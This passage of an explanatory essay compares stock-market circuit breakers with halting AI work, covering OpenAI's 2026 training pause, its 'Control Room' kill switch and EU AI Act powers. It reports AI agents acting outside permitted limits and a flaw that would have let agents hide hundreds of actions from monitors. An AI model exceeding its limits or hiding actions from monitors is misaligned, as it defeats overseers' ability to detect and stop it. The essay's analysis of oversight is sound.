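The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts "worked as intended" and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, so they were partly judging their own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened immediately after trading resumed. But investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, and the study concluded that the halts helped steady the market.

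*Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by a trade association of exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before halts rather than rush to sell before the market closed, as some economists fear. It also found that trading became cheaper afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the wider gaps in the other study unless the two measured different periods.

Nobody can say how much of the calm came from the halts, because four halts in ten days are a small sample and the Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later. There is much less doubt that the halts stopped trading, since programs that could act in millionths of a second had to wait 15 minutes on 18 March.

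This is control by halting, and it did not require the other three kinds. Nobody approved individual trades or foresaw the day's prices, and the programs resumed trading for profit when the market reopened. Software triggered even the halts, at thresholds people had chosen years earlier.

### OpenAI's pause

AI agents have repeatedly acted outside their permitted limits in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. After one such case in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI tightened its security, cut training off from the Internet and used teams of its own agents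 to look for weaknesses. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and Condon reports that it expects to "hit pause" again.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the problem and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. People were then confused about whether to stop it, and about two and a half hours passed before somebody shut it down by hand. The model did not resist being switched off, and the people in charge could have stopped it sooner.

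In November, OpenAI announced a central system for halting research jobs, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from an AI model, the software that runs the model first checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. If somebody has cancelled the number, the job gets no more output. This doesn't require the job's cooperation, just as a bank can refuse a card payment without the cardholder's cooperation. The cut-off takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, every job is refused.

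CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. Detection is the weaker part of the system. Earlier in 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the fixes. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room, which also cannot stop models running on other people's computers, including models that anyone can download.

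The pause shows that one leading company can halt and resume its most advanced work. It also shows some control over aims, because the company decides what to train and under what conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company says it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its requirements slow releases.

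But OpenAI set these requirements itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before any leading training run continues, but calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star". None of this binds OpenAI's rivals. The pause also lasted only eleven days, so it is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a long one.

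### Powers over every company in a market

The European Union has rules that bind competing AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

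The Commission has so far only sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and it received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January.

The Act makes exceptions for research, so the Commission's authority over it is uncertain. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during a test, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission can act after an accident but has much less power to prevent one.

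An order to withdraw a model could halt it, and the Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks gives the public some say over aims. Both apply to every company that sells in Europe, so a company does not lose European customers to a less careful competitor by obeying. But a model withdrawn from Europe could still run in the United States or China. Trading halts work better because they bind every exchange that deals in American shares, whereas no authority covers every company that trains AI.

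Governments could agree to a treaty limiting AI training, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of them. Checking compliance would be harder. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed using a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists traced it by measuring the air. Training an AI model releases no comparable gas, although the data centre it needs is difficult to hide.
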